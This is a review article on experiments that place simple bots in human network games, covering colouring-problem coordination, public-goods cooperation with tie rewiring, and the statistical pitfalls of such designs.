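# How a few bots steer human groups: evidence from network experiments

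## How a bot is put into a human group experiment

Researchers in sociology, economics and computer science run experiments in which people play a group game alongside bots. A bot is a software player that takes a participant's place or joins the group and follows a programmed rule. A mixed group contains both people and bots. The researchers want to know whether a mixed group as a whole agrees sooner, shares more or votes differently than a group of people alone.

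Older work on people and computers is only partly useful here, because most of it concerns one person facing one machine, as Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. In a group, a change in one person's behaviour affects others, who respond in turn. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Human-machine social systems* that nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of the humans or the machines taken separately. Researchers have to assemble the group and observe it.

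### The basic design

The experimenter recruits people through an online labour market such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers do short paid tasks, or invites them to a laboratory with linked computers. Typically each person reads the instructions, plays a practice game and answers questions about the rules, and those who fail drop out. The software then forms a group of perhaps twenty people and places them in a network, which determines whom each player can see or affect. A link between two players is called a tie, and a player's degree is the number of ties they have. In a group of twenty, a player with degree four sees the choices of four neighbours but not those of the other fifteen players. Some games let players make and break ties, while others keep the network fixed.

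Play then runs in rounds or against a clock. The players choose, see what their neighbours chose, and choose again. A session is one complete game played by one group. Payment depends on the choices, usually through a bonus on top of a flat fee, so following or ignoring a bot affects what a player earns.

To isolate the effect of the bots, the experimenter runs many sessions and randomly assigns whole groups to have bots or not. If only half the members of a group had bots for neighbours, the bots would still affect the other half indirectly, so that half could not serve as a control. Medical researchers face the same problem with villages and schools, and call this design a cluster-randomised trial.

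A difference between a group with bots and an all-human group could come from the numbers of players or ties rather than from the bots' rule. If three bots replace three people in a group of twenty, the experiment compares seventeen people with twenty. If the bots are added to the full group, the mixed group has more players and more ties than the human one. One remedy is to add a condition with the same number of bots in the same positions, but without the feature being tested. In Shirado and Christakis (2020), *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, bots could suggest changes in who was connected to whom, and the experiment included sessions in which the bots played the game but suggested nothing. Tsvetkova and colleagues also propose comparing mixed groups with groups made up only of machines, and hidden bots with bots that people know about.

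### Why researchers use software instead of actors

Psychologists have long used confederates, people who work for the experimenter and pose as ordinary participants. A confederate can get tired or warm to a friendly partner, and may know what the experiment is supposed to show and accidentally reveal it. A bot applies the same rule in every session. The experimenter can change one number in that rule, such as the share of moves the bot picks at random, while keeping everything else the same, and another laboratory can run the same code.

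Experimental economists began using computer players decades ago. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 of their experiments and sorted them by purpose. Some use the computer to fix the behavior of one side of a game, which leaves fewer explanations for what the people on the other side do. Others use it to create a player that a person couldn't be expected to imitate exactly, such as one who always copies a partner's last move. The drawback, as March notes, is less realism, because what people do with an unwavering partner may be a poor guide to what they do with a human one. Shirado and Christakis are more hopeful. They treat the bot's rule as an abstract principle that a person could also follow, so that the bot stands in for a well-meaning human member of the group.

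In many of the network experiments, researchers keep the bots secret so that people don't treat them differently. This conflicts with the norms of experimental economics, which rule out deceiving participants, and March's review excludes every study that deceived them. Experimenters also have less control over a bot when a large language model chooses its moves or writes its messages. They know the instructions and the model version, but not the rule that connects a situation to a reply, and the same situation can produce different replies.

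### Three families of task

In a coordination game, everyone gains if their choices fit together, so the difficulty is finding choices that do. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cho are in a line with Ben in the middle. Each picks green or orange, and all three earn a bonus once no two neighbours have the same colour. Ana and Ben start on green, and Cho starts on orange. If only Ana switches, the group solves the puzzle. If only Ben switches, he clashes with Cho instead. If Ana and Ben switch at the same moment, all three are orange and there are two clashes instead of one. All three want the group to succeed, but sensible moves can undo each other, partly because Ana cannot see Cho. "Better for the group" means that it reaches a solution at all, or reaches it sooner.

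Some coordination games reward players for matching, as when three people must agree on one name for an unfamiliar face. If the group would do equally well with either of two names, the experimenter just records which one it adopts.

A public-goods game creates a conflict of interest because contributing costs the individual and benefits the others. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho each get a dollar, and whatever they put into a common pot is doubled and split equally among them. If all three contribute, each ends with $2. If Ana keeps her dollar while the others contribute, the pot holds $4, so Ana ends with $2.33 and the others with $1.33 each. Each player earns more by keeping the dollar, whatever the others do. But if all three keep their dollars, each ends with only $1. In these games, a "better" outcome for the group usually means that more people contribute.

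The group's earnings are another possible measure, and they may not rise with its level of cooperation. In the network version that Shirado and Christakis used, a cooperating player pays 5 cents for each neighbour and every neighbour receives 10, so the group gains 5 cents per tie. A group in which everybody cooperates but few ties remain can therefore earn less than a well-connected group with some free riders.

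In opinion and voting tasks, a group makes a judgement. If there is a true answer, "better" means closer to it, but that could refer to the individuals' answers or the group's. Suppose a jar holds 110 sweets and our three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average is exactly right, although their individual errors are 30, 10 and 40. After seeing one another's guesses, they all settle on 100. Two of them are now much closer to the truth and the third is no further away, but the group's average is off by 10.

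When a question has no true answer, the experimenter must choose what counts as a better outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer the red party, Cho prefers the blue, and everyone earns money only if the vote is unanimous. A few bots that always declare for blue might persuade Ana and Ben that red has no chance. The group would then agree and collect its bonus, but two of its three members would have voted against their own preference. The bots helped if the experimenter measures agreement, but did harm if the experimenter measures how well the vote represents what people wanted.

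### One group, one observation

Suppose an experimenter gives a colouring puzzle to ten groups of twenty people, five with added bots and five without. Four of the five groups with bots solve it, compared with two of the five without. That means 80 of the 100 people in groups with bots succeeded, compared with 40 of the 100 in groups without. A standard test that treats these 200 people as independent gives a probability below one in ten million that a gap this large would arise by chance.

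That figure is badly wrong because the twenty members of a group succeed or fail together, so the experiment produced ten independent outcomes, not two hundred. If the bots had no effect and six of the ten groups were going to solve the puzzle anyway, one condition would still end up at least two successes ahead of the other in 132 of the 252 ways to pick the five groups that receive bots. Chance alone would thus produce a gap this large more than half the time.

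Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of the handbook that medical reviewers use, describe this mistake under the name "unit-of-analysis error". It makes confidence intervals too narrow and produces false positives. They also give a formula for its size. Let M be the number of people in a group and let ICC, the intracluster correlation, measure how alike the members of one group are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. The design effect is then

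1 + (M − 1) × ICC,

and dividing the number of people by it gives the number of independent people the data are worth. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, work this out for groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.05 and get 1.95, which would cut 200 people to about 103. At a correlation of 0.3 the same 200 are worth 30. At 1, which is the case of a puzzle that the whole group either solves or does not, they are worth 10, the number of groups. Higgins and colleagues regard values under 0.05 as typical, but their cases are mostly classrooms and clinics. Players who react to each other every few seconds could easily end up far more alike.

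Fréchette (2006), in *Session Effects in the Laboratory*, distinguishes two reasons why people in the same session come to behave alike. They may share conditions, such as the hour of the day or a confusing answer the experimenter gave to somebody's question, or they may influence one another during play. In bot experiments, researchers are studying that influence, so they cannot design it away. A common remedy is to compare session averages, but Fréchette notes that this discards a good deal of information and so loses power to detect a real effect. For questions about individuals, such as whether a person next to a bot changes colour more often, a multilevel model can use every choice while accounting for the similarity within groups.

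There is some dispute about what the unit should be, partly because the word "session" is ambiguous. Fréchette uses it to mean a sitting in the laboratory, which may include several groups that never interact. *Clustering Standard Errors at the "Session" Level* argues against using the sitting as the default unit, because the experiment's design should determine the unit and choosing the wrong level can itself create false positives. For group outcomes in network experiments, the design clearly makes the unit the set of players who can affect one another, directly or through a chain of ties.

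These studies are therefore smaller than they look. Shirado and Christakis recruited 1,024 people, a large sample for the field, but that made only 64 groups, eight for each condition. With so few groups, those in one condition can differ by chance from those in another before any bot has acted, so it is worth checking where each condition started as well as where it finished.

### What "a few bots" can mean

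Whether the bots in the same experiment were "few" depends on how they are counted. In the first part, some groups of 16 people played without bots, and each of the other groups received 16 bots, each tied to a different person. In the second part, the group received a single bot with five ties. The table counts the bots in each part in three ways. Its figures for ties assume the intended starting density, with ties between 36 (30%) of the 120 possible pairs of people.

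| What one counts | Sixteen bots, one tie each | One bot, five ties |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players | 50% (16 of 32) | 6% (1 of 17) |
| Share of ties at the start | 31% (16 of 52) | 12% (5 of 41) |
| Share of people with a bot as neighbour | 100% (16 of 16) | 31% (5 of 16) |

Shirado and Christakis prefer another measure, the bots' share of all *possible* ties, which is 11.8% for the sixteen bots. Together, those bots had about as many ties as three average people. The same intervention can therefore be reported as half the group, a third of its ties or about 12% of its possible ties. All three figures are correct, so a study with "50% bots" and another with "12% bots" may have used the same intervention.

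When players can talk, the bots' share of messages also matters. Three bots in a group of twenty are 15% of the players, but if each writes twelve messages while each of the seventeen people writes two, the bots write just over half of the messages. Similar gaps occur on live platforms such as Wikipedia, where bots are far fewer than human editors but make a disproportionately large share of the edits, according to Tsvetkova and colleagues.

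### People who never meet the bot

A bot directly affects the people linked to it. It also indirectly affects people who never meet it, when its neighbours change their behaviour and their own neighbours respond. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) defines interference as one person's outcome depending on treatments that other people received. Researchers running an ordinary drug trial hope to have no interference. But when a bot is meant to steer a whole group through a handful of ties, most of its effect may have to reach people indirectly.

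Suppose that in groups without bots people contribute in 40% of rounds. In groups with one bot, the five people linked to it contribute in 70% of rounds and the eleven others in 55%. The direct effect is the difference between linked and unlinked people within the mixed groups, which is 15 percentage points. The indirect effect is the difference between the unlinked people and people in groups without bots, which is also 15 points. The total effect on the linked people is 30 points, and the overall effect, averaged across all sixteen people, is about 20. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) sets out these four effects, following the statisticians Hudgens and Halloran. Only the direct effect can be estimated from the mixed groups alone, so an experiment without bot-free groups cannot detect the other three.

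In their scheme, chance decides which members of a group receive the treatment, but bot experiments often break this condition. An experimenter may deliberately put the bot in a well-connected position, and its neighbours may then differ from the other players before play begins. Where players can drop ties, the people still linked to the bot in the last round are partly those who chose to stay. A common simplifying assumption is that only the fraction of treated people in a group matters, not who they are. This is also hard to justify in a network, because a bot next to a hub reaches far more people than a bot at the edge. With sixteen bots that have one tie each, everyone has a bot as a neighbour, so there is no unlinked person left for comparison.

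Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that bots may also influence people they have no tie to. People who know or suspect that machines are present may treat each other differently, including humans they mistake for bots.

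## Bots that sometimes act at random in a coordination problem

In the colouring puzzle with Ana, Ben and Cho, two sensible moves made at the same time could cancel each other out. Larger groups can also get stuck with one remaining clash that no single player can remove, so somebody has to make a move that looks wrong. A researcher can program a bot to make such moves now and then. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether this helps, three years before their study of cooperation.

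### The colour coordination game

The game comes from *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006), the first experiment to run it with people. University of Pennsylvania students each controlled one position in a network of 38 and had to pick a colour that differed from every neighbour's. The software offered only the minimum number of colours the network needed. The task resembles assigning rooms to events when overlapping events cannot share a room.

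The students solved 31 of 38 games within the five minutes allowed, half of those in 44 seconds or less. Six of the seven failures occurred on networks built by "preferential attachment". Such a network grows one player at a time, and newcomers are more likely to link to players who already have many ties, so a few players become hubs. A simple computer program that repeatedly picked a clashing player and changed their colour solved these networks with relatively few changes. When the students could see the whole network, they failed in all four games on networks of this type, although the same view sped them up on networks based on a ring.

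Many students reported that they sometimes created a clash on purpose to shake up a group that seemed stuck. In the game records, Kearns and colleagues found 181 cases where a player with no clashes switched to a colour that caused one. They excluded switches made within two seconds, which might have been slow reactions.

### How a group gets stuck

A group of six shows why someone might make bots act at random. Ana and Ben are neighbours. Cho and Dev are tied only to Ana, and Eve and Finn only to Ben. Players can choose only green or orange. Suppose Ana and Ben are green and the other four are orange, so the only clash is between Ana and Ben. If Ana switches to orange, she stops clashing with Ben but starts clashing with Cho and Dev. Ben has the same problem with Eve and Finn. The other four have no clashes, and each would create one by switching. This is a local minimum because no single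 player can improve the situation, although a better state exists for the group.

Now suppose Cho switches to green for no good reason.

| Move | Ana | Ben | Cho | Dev | Eve and Finn | Clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | green | green | orange | orange | orange | 1 |
| Cho switches | green | green | green | orange | orange | 2 |
| Ana switches | orange | green | green | orange | orange | 1 |
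| Dev switches | orange | green | green | green | orange | 0 |

Cho's mistake makes things worse for a moment, but it gives Ana a reason to move. After that, everybody's ordinary self-interest finishes the job.

Cho now clashes with Ana, and if Cho switches back before Ana reacts, the group returns to where it started. A mistake by Ana is more likely to help. If she turns orange, she clashes with both Cho and Dev, and the group can finish if either of them changes color before she changes back. Her mistake gives two people a reason to act instead of one, which is one reason to expect an erratic player with many ties to help more.

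In *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) call this six-player arrangement a "bowtie" and identify it as the smallest network in which their simulated two-colour players can get permanently stuck. Those players are greedy, meaning that each always picks the colour with the fewest clashes. The researchers checked every combination of starting colours and order of play, and greedy players got stuck in 29 of 120 cases, or about 24%.

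### Three bots among seventeen people

Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions. For each session, software used preferential attachment to generate a new network of 20 positions. Players chose among three colours (green, orange and purple), could change their choice at any time, and saw only their own colour and their neighbours'. Everyone received $2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to $3, which shrank over time. A group earned no bonus if any neighbours' colours still clashed after five minutes. Every network was solvable, with between 6 and 13,824 solutions.

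Twenty people played in each of the 30 control sessions. In 180 other sessions, three bots took the places of three people. Every 1.5 seconds, which is roughly how long people in a pilot test took to click a given colour, each bot applied this rule:

1. With a fixed probability (the noise), pick one of the three colours at random.
2. Otherwise, check whether the current colour is the least common among the neighbours. Keep it if so, and switch to the least common colour if not.

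The bots' noise level was 0%, 10% or 30%. At 10%, a bot picked a colour at random about once every 15 seconds, and a third of those picks were the colour it already had. Together, the three bots therefore changed colour at random once every seven or eight seconds.

The researchers also varied the bots' placement, putting them in the three positions with the most ties, the three with the fewest, or three chosen at random. The three noise levels and three placements made nine conditions, each with 20 sessions. Participants didn't know that bots were present, except for 340 extra people in a separate test of disclosure.

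The remaining 20 sessions had no bots of this kind. The researchers calculated every solution to the network, picked one, and fixed the three best-connected positions to their colours in that solution for the whole game. These sessions served as a benchmark, because choosing the fixed colours required knowledge of the entire network, which no player or bot had.

The table shows how many of the 20 groups in each bot condition solved the problem, followed by the median time. Unsolved sessions count as 300 seconds. Without bots, 20 of 30 groups solved it, and the median time was 232.4 seconds.

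| Position of the bots | 0% noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ties | 12 (170.6 s) | **17 (103.1 s)** | 10 (298.1 s) |
| Random | 9 (300.0 s) | 11 (269.1 s) | 10 (297.3 s) |
| Fewest ties | 10 (267.2 s) | 13 (159.3 s) | 14 (70.6 s) |

With 10% noise at the hubs, 85% of groups solved the puzzle, compared with 67% of the all-human groups, and the median time was 55.6% shorter. Groups with fixed colours at the hubs, calculated in advance, succeeded in 18 of 20 sessions with a median time of 133.1 seconds. Shirado and Christakis conclude that the slightly noisy bots did as well as the fixed colours. The difference between the two was not significant (P = 0.675), but with 20 sessions on each side, the test could have missed a fairly large one.

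### Too little noise and too much

Noiseless bots at the hubs reduced the total number of clashes, but the clashes that nobody could resolve alone lasted longer. The people around these bots also became more cautious. In all-human sessions, the errant rate, which is how often people who were already doing as well as possible locally switched to a worse colour, was about 4%. It fell with noiseless bots at the hubs, and people with a middling number of ties in particular got stuck.

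Bots with 30% noise kept disturbing parts of the network that were already in order. This increased the overall number of clashes, and even people at the edge of the network began to play more erratically. Only bots with 10% noise reduced both the number of clashes and the time groups spent on clashes that nobody could resolve alone. With these bots, people in well-connected positions became more willing to make a locally bad move, and people at the edge became steadier.

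Shirado and Christakis also report that unresolvable conflicts took up less time between pairs of people who had no bot as a neighbour. They interpret this as a cascade in which the bots changed how people played with one another. That is plausible, but the measure is the total seconds of conflict in a session. Conflict has less time to accumulate in a session that ends after 100 seconds than in one that runs for 230, so some of the reduction would appear even if nobody had changed how they played.

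The errant rate doesn't have this problem, because it counts bad moves per opportunity, but its results are more mixed. In sessions with 10% noise, each additional bot neighbour raised the odds of an errant move by about 20%, while people with no bot neighbour behaved much the same as in sessions with noiseless bots. With 30% noise, even people with no bot neighbour became clearly more erratic. The evidence that randomness spreads beyond the bots' neighbours is therefore strongest for the bots with 30% noise, which didn't help.

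After the game, people rated how satisfied they were with their neighbours' actions, and they gave lower ratings when the bots among those neighbours were noisier. Noiseless bots were the most popular, though groups did better with bots that had 10% noise. Players couldn't drop ties in this game, so they couldn't cut off a neighbour who was annoying but useful.

### One condition out of nine

The main result depends on one of the nine bot conditions. A log-rank test, which compares how quickly sessions reach a solution over the whole five minutes, gives P = 0.015 for the difference between the 10% hub bots and the control. In the other eight comparisons with the control, the lowest P value is 0.257. Taken together, the bots didn't help. Groups solved 59% of the sessions with bots (106 of 180), compared with 67% of those without.

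If researchers make nine independent comparisons and bots have no effect, at least one P value will fall below 0.05 about 37% of the time. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each P value by the number of comparisons. Here it turns 0.015 into 0.135, which is not significant by the usual standard. Shirado and Christakis instead began with a single test of whether all ten conditions, including the control, had the same pattern of solution times, and it gave P = 0.024. That is good evidence that some conditions differ, but the difference could be between two kinds of bot, so the test doesn't show that groups with any kind of bot did better than groups of people alone.

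The answer also depends on which test one corrects. The networks varied greatly in difficulty, and a comparison that adjusts for the number of solutions gives P = 0.005 for the 10% hub bots, or 0.045 when multiplied by nine, just below the threshold. The adjustment is reasonable, since chance may have given some conditions easier networks. Still, a result that passes with one defensible analysis and fails with another is only suggestive.

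The evidence is also stronger for speed than for success. Ignoring time, 17 of 20 groups solved the puzzle against 20 of 30, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five (Fisher's exact test). The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of at least 30 percentage points, but they found a difference of 18.

The median time is also unreliable with so few sessions. Groups with the noisiest bots in the least connected positions had the lowest median in the table, 70.6 seconds. Twelve of those 20 groups finished within 90 seconds, but six never finished, and the difference from the control was not significant (log-rank test, P = 0.285). The low median alone is therefore not enough to show that this arrangement works best.

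Shirado and Christakis also found that the benefit depended on the difficulty of the network. They modeled how noise, position and the number of solutions jointly affect the rate at which groups finish. In this model, 10% noise at the hubs helped most on networks with few solutions, and its advantage over noiseless hub bots shrank as the number of solutions grew (P = 0.016 for the three-way interaction). This fits the theory well, because a group with thousands of solutions within reach seldom needs help getting unstuck.

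The model covers only the 180 sessions with bots, so it compares bots with other bots and can't show that they beat people on hard networks. It also estimates seventeen coefficients from only 106 solved sessions, which makes the estimates very imprecise. The ratio for the extra benefit of combining 10% noise with a central position has a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 359,000. A simpler model without interactions supports 10% noise over none (P = 0.024). It gives P = 0.109 for central placement, although the article's text lists that as significant too.

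### Randomness among artificial players

Simulations can show whether random choices alone are enough to free a stuck group, but they can't settle how people react to a neighbour who acts at random. Jones and colleagues replaced all the people with simple programs. Some were greedy and others sometimes chose at random, and the researchers compared different ways of being random.

One rule resembles that of the 2017 bots: with some probability the agent picks a random colour, whatever its situation. Under another rule, the agent picks at random only when it has a clash that it can't remove. The second rule seems more sensible because it avoids needless mistakes. In the bowtie, however, Cho, Dev, Eve and Finn have no clashes, so under the second rule they never move, and only Ana or Ben can break the deadlock. If each agent has a probability *r* of being a noisy one, the chance that the group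 stays stuck is

(29/120) × (1 − *r*)⁶ under the first rule, and

(29/120) × (1 − *r*)² under the second.

At *r* = 0.15, which corresponds to three bots in a network of 20, the chance of permanent gridlock falls from 24% to about 9% under the first rule, but only to 17% under the second. Jones and colleagues suggest that this may explain how so few bots could affect people so much. When only a few players are willing to act at random, they need to do so even when they have no problem of their own.

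The ranking of the rules reverses when nearly all agents are noisy. In simulated networks of 50 and 500 agents, indiscriminate noise often prevented the group from settling because some agent kept undoing a finished solution. Under the most successful rule, agents picked a colour at random only if they had a colour clash they could not avoid and none of their neighbours had just changed colour. When almost all agents followed this rule, they nearly always found a solution.

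The best amount of noise also varied with the network. Indiscriminate noise hindered coordination when agents had an average of 20 neighbours. With an average of two, a low level of noise spread over many agents worked best in the smaller networks, and no setting worked well in the larger ones. These results give no reason to expect 10% to be the best level elsewhere. Noise also took time to help. At first, no noisy rule removed clashes faster than the greedy one, so a group with a short deadline might do better without noise.

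These simulations used two colours, and Jones and colleagues warn that a third changes the analysis because the structures that trap a group become much larger. That is true of their greedy agents, which choose at random when two colours are equally good. But the 2017 bots kept their colour in a tie, and six such players are again enough to trap a group. If Ana and Ben are both green, and each has one orange and one purple outer neighbour, every colour would cause each of them exactly one clash, so neither has a reason to switch. A player who switched for no gain would free the group, which is a much smaller sacrifice than the one needed to escape the bowtie.

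### Would people take the risk themselves?

In *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, a commentary published alongside the 2017 experiment, Gächter (2017) proposes also using noisy bots to stand in for human "disruptors", people who try something new without fully understanding the situation. The control sessions probably included some disruptors. In those sessions, groups did best when their well-connected members made a moderate number of errant moves.

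Gächter also points to a limitation of the game. Everyone's pay depended on the whole group's success, so a locally bad move carried no extra penalty for the person who made it. In many organisations, people are held responsible for their own part of the work. He compares this to the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, so both may settle for rabbits. Models of such games in which players occasionally make mistakes predict that groups will end up with the safe but inferior outcome. He therefore suggests repeating the network experiment with rewards for local as well as global success.

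Kearns and colleagues had already tested something similar without bots. In one session, the students earned $5 only if the entire network was free of clashes. In the other, each student earned $5 if their own colour differed from their neighbours' at the end. They saw no notable difference in performance between the two sessions. This is mildly reassuring, but each payment scheme was tested on only one group of students.

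### Later experiments with people

As of December 2026, nobody had published a direct replication of the 2017 experiment with new groups of people. Replications elsewhere in the social sciences have typically found much smaller effects than the original studies, so the 55.6% figure is probably too high even if the effect is real. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on mixed groups, says that researchers still need to do basic experiments, such as comparing the effects of a person and a machine in the same network position.

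The closest extension changes both the task and the type of randomness. In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (Ueshima, Jones and Christakis, 2024), 125 groups of 15 people searched for the highest-scoring word among 20,000 English nouns. Words with similar meanings had similar scores, so a good guess was a clue to where other high-scoring words were. For most groups, the researchers made the search harder by raising the scores of words around a decoy. This created a high-scoring region that did not contain the best word, like a local minimum in the colouring game.

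Two bots passed words between distant parts of the network. Each collected its neighbours' latest guesses, selected one and sent it to the other bot, which showed it to its own neighbours. Depending on the game, the bots selected a random guess, the guess most similar to the others, or the least similar one. Every group also played once without bots and once with each person working alone.

People did better in groups than alone, but none of the bots, including the random ones, improved on the all-human groups on average. The "most similar" bots did relatively well on easier problems, where there was no decoy or the decoy affected few words, whereas the noisy bots of 2017 had helped on harder ones. This result holds only for the average quality of all guesses. Ueshima and colleagues found no significant pattern for the best word each group discovered, which determined the players' pay, and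 they warn about false discoveries. The bots also added ties to the network, which complicates the comparison with all-human groups.

This result doesn't refute the 2017 finding, because relaying a random guess spreads an idea somebody already had, whereas a bot that picks a random colour introduces a move nobody would have chosen. But the evidence that random behaviour generally helps human groups still comes from only one task and one successful condition.

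Recent work with language models shows what happens in this kind of problem when players are too alike. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, each player repeatedly chooses one of two roads and wants to be on the emptier one. As in the colouring game, players gain by choosing differently from one another. The researchers told 50 language-model agents which road had been less crowded and warned them that others might therefore switch to it. Almost all the agents stayed on the crowded road, and their average journey took 95 minutes. If each agent had tossed a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes, close to the best possible 60.

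All-human groups stayed near an even split between the roads on their own. In 24 groups that mixed people and agents, the split became more uneven as the share of agents rose, and people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

Players who can talk can use randomness more efficiently. *AgentsNet* (2025), a set of coordination tests for language-model agents, includes a colouring task in which neighbours exchange messages. In one run with eight agents, an agent proposed that everyone pick a random number and that those with higher numbers choose their colours first. The numbers set the order once, so nobody has to keep making mistakes. The people in the 2017 experiment could signal to each other only by changing colour.

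## Bots that change who is connected to whom

Players in the colouring game could not change their neighbours. When players can make and break ties, a bot can also influence the group by changing who plays with whom. This matters most in public-goods games, where people who are tired of contributing to free riders can break ties with them rather than stop contributing.

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* that cooperation stayed high in groups without bots when people could update their ties often. People tended to drop players who gave nothing and link to those who gave. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that selfish players often became isolated, and that those who had refused to share were twice as eager to share after being excluded.

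Too much freedom to rewire can hurt cooperation, as can too little. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) reports 90 sessions at nine rewiring rates. The rewiring rate is the share of all pairs of players who get a chance to change their tie each round. Cooperation held up best at 70%. At 30% it still declined, because people collected ties without being selective about partners. At 100%, free riders attached themselves to cooperative players faster than those players could drop them.

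### What a tie is worth

In their 2020 experiment, Shirado and Christakis tested whether bots could speed up the useful kind of rewiring. Each group of 16 people played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. In each round, a player either cooperated with all neighbours, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defected against all of them, paying and giving nothing. A "defector" here is someone who defected in the latest round, and many defectors later cooperated.

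Suppose Ana has four neighbours. Cooperating costs her 20 cents, and her earnings for the round depend on how many of the four cooperate.

| Neighbours who cooperate | Ana cooperates | Ana defects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +20 cents | +40 cents |
| 2 | 0 | +20 cents |
| 0 | −20 cents | 0 |

Defecting earns Ana 5 cents more per neighbour, or 20 cents in total, whatever her neighbours do, so the temptation to defect grows with every tie she adds. If she cooperates, an extra neighbour earns her 5 cents if they also cooperate and costs her 5 cents if they defect. If she defects, an extra neighbour earns her 10 cents if they cooperate and costs her nothing if they defect. A defector interested only in money therefore has no reason to refuse a tie, while a cooperator has good reason to avoid ties to defectors.

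### Offers to link and offers to leave

After each round of choices, the software picked 5% of the pairs of people at random, or about 6 of the 120 pairs. One person in each pair could then break their tie, or form one if none existed, without the other's consent. Before deciding, this person saw what the other had just done and how many cooperative neighbours the other had.

In Experiment 1, most groups received 16 bots, each with a single tie to a different person. In three conditions the bots always cooperated, and each also gave its human neighbour one extra offer per round to change a tie with another person:

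- Random bots picked the other person regardless of what that person had done.
- Linking bots offered a new tie to someone who had just cooperated. Shirado and Christakis call this the "engaged" strategy.
- Cutting bots offered to break a tie with someone who had just defected. This is the "disengaged" strategy.

People could decline the bots' offers. In two other conditions, the bots made no offers and either always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the human neighbour's previous choice.

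The table shows the share of people who cooperated, averaged over the eight groups in each condition. The last column gives the average trend across all rounds, estimated with Shirado and Christakis's statistical model of individual choices, so it may differ from the change between the first round and the last.

| Condition | First round | Last round | Change in the odds of cooperating, per round |
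|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% | −13% |
| Random offers | 67.2% | 68.1% | −4% |
| Offers to link to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% | −12% |
| Offers to drop defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% | +9% |

Bots that always cooperated and bots that played tit-for-tat did not stop the decline in cooperation. With either type, the odds of cooperating fell by 11 or 12% per round, almost as fast as without bots. The always-cooperating bots gave away a total of $1.60 per round, the same as the cutting bots, so the gifts alone can't explain why groups with cutting bots did better.

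### Why links to cooperators backfired

Suppose Ana is defecting, and two of her four neighbours cooperate. Ben is cooperating, as are three of his four. A bot offers Ana a tie to Ben, and she takes it. The new tie might win Ana over to cooperating, but it also gives Ben a second defecting neighbour.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's cooperating neighbours | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Ana's earnings per round | 20 cents | 30 cents |
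| Ben's cooperating neighbours | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Ben's earnings per round | 10 cents | 5 cents |

Ana has gained 10 cents per round without changing her behaviour, and cooperating would now cost her 25 cents instead of 20. Ben's earnings have halved. In the experiment, people cooperated more when more of their neighbours did, but less when they had more neighbours. These two effects nearly cancel out for Ana, but both push Ben towards defecting.

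Ben would probably have refused the tie if he could have. In *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, Zhu (2026) reanalysed 80 sessions of a similar game in which both people had to agree to a new tie. Cooperators accepted only about a fifth of offers to link to a defector, while defectors accepted well over four fifths of offers to link to a cooperator. The linking bots let defectors connect to cooperators despite this reluctance.

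If Ben does give up, his other neighbours suffer too. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* compared networks that gave people different amounts of control over their ties. Both selfish and cooperative behaviour spread between neighbours in relatively fixed networks, but only selfish behaviour spread in more changeable ones. So in a changeable network, a new tie between a defector and a cooperator is more likely to produce a second defector than a second cooperator.

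The linking bots clearly did worse than the random ones, but it is less clear that they did worse than no bots. Groups with linking bots started 5 percentage points above the groups without bots and ended 5 points below them, but their average decline per round was slightly slower. These groups mainly missed out on the benefit that extra chances to rewire could have brought.

The cutting bots helped both early and late in the game. A cooperator who drops a defector saves 5 cents per round and has a more cooperative neighbourhood. Defectors also got offers to cut ties, and could leave other defectors. At first the groups had fewer ties, which also made cooperating cheaper. After a few rounds people began to add ties again, and by the end their networks were about as dense as those of groups without bots. Meanwhile, cooperators had formed clusters, and they gradually came to earn more than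 defectors, which happened in no other condition of Experiment 1.

### A single bot that adapts

In Experiment 2, Shirado and Christakis added one bot with five ties to each of eight groups. It always cooperated, and it treated each person it had a tie with according to this rule:

1. If the person defected in the last round, drop them and link to a randomly chosen cooperator instead.
2. If the person cooperated but has a neighbour who defected, offer them the chance to drop that neighbour. If there are several such neighbours, pick one at random.
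3. If the person and all their neighbours cooperated, offer them a tie to another cooperator.

Cooperation developed significantly better in the groups with a bot than in those without (P < 0.001). Early on, the bot mostly searched for cooperative partners and then helped them leave defectors. In later rounds, more than half of its interventions were offers of new ties, and the bot gradually moved to the edge of the network.

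Shirado and Christakis describe these later offers as the same strategy that had failed in Experiment 1, now applied at the right time. But the recipients also differed. The linking bots had made offers to everyone, including defectors, while the single bot made them only to cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated. Each new tie therefore joined two cooperators, and both earned 5 cents more per round. The bot could apply this rule often only once such neighbourhoods had become common.

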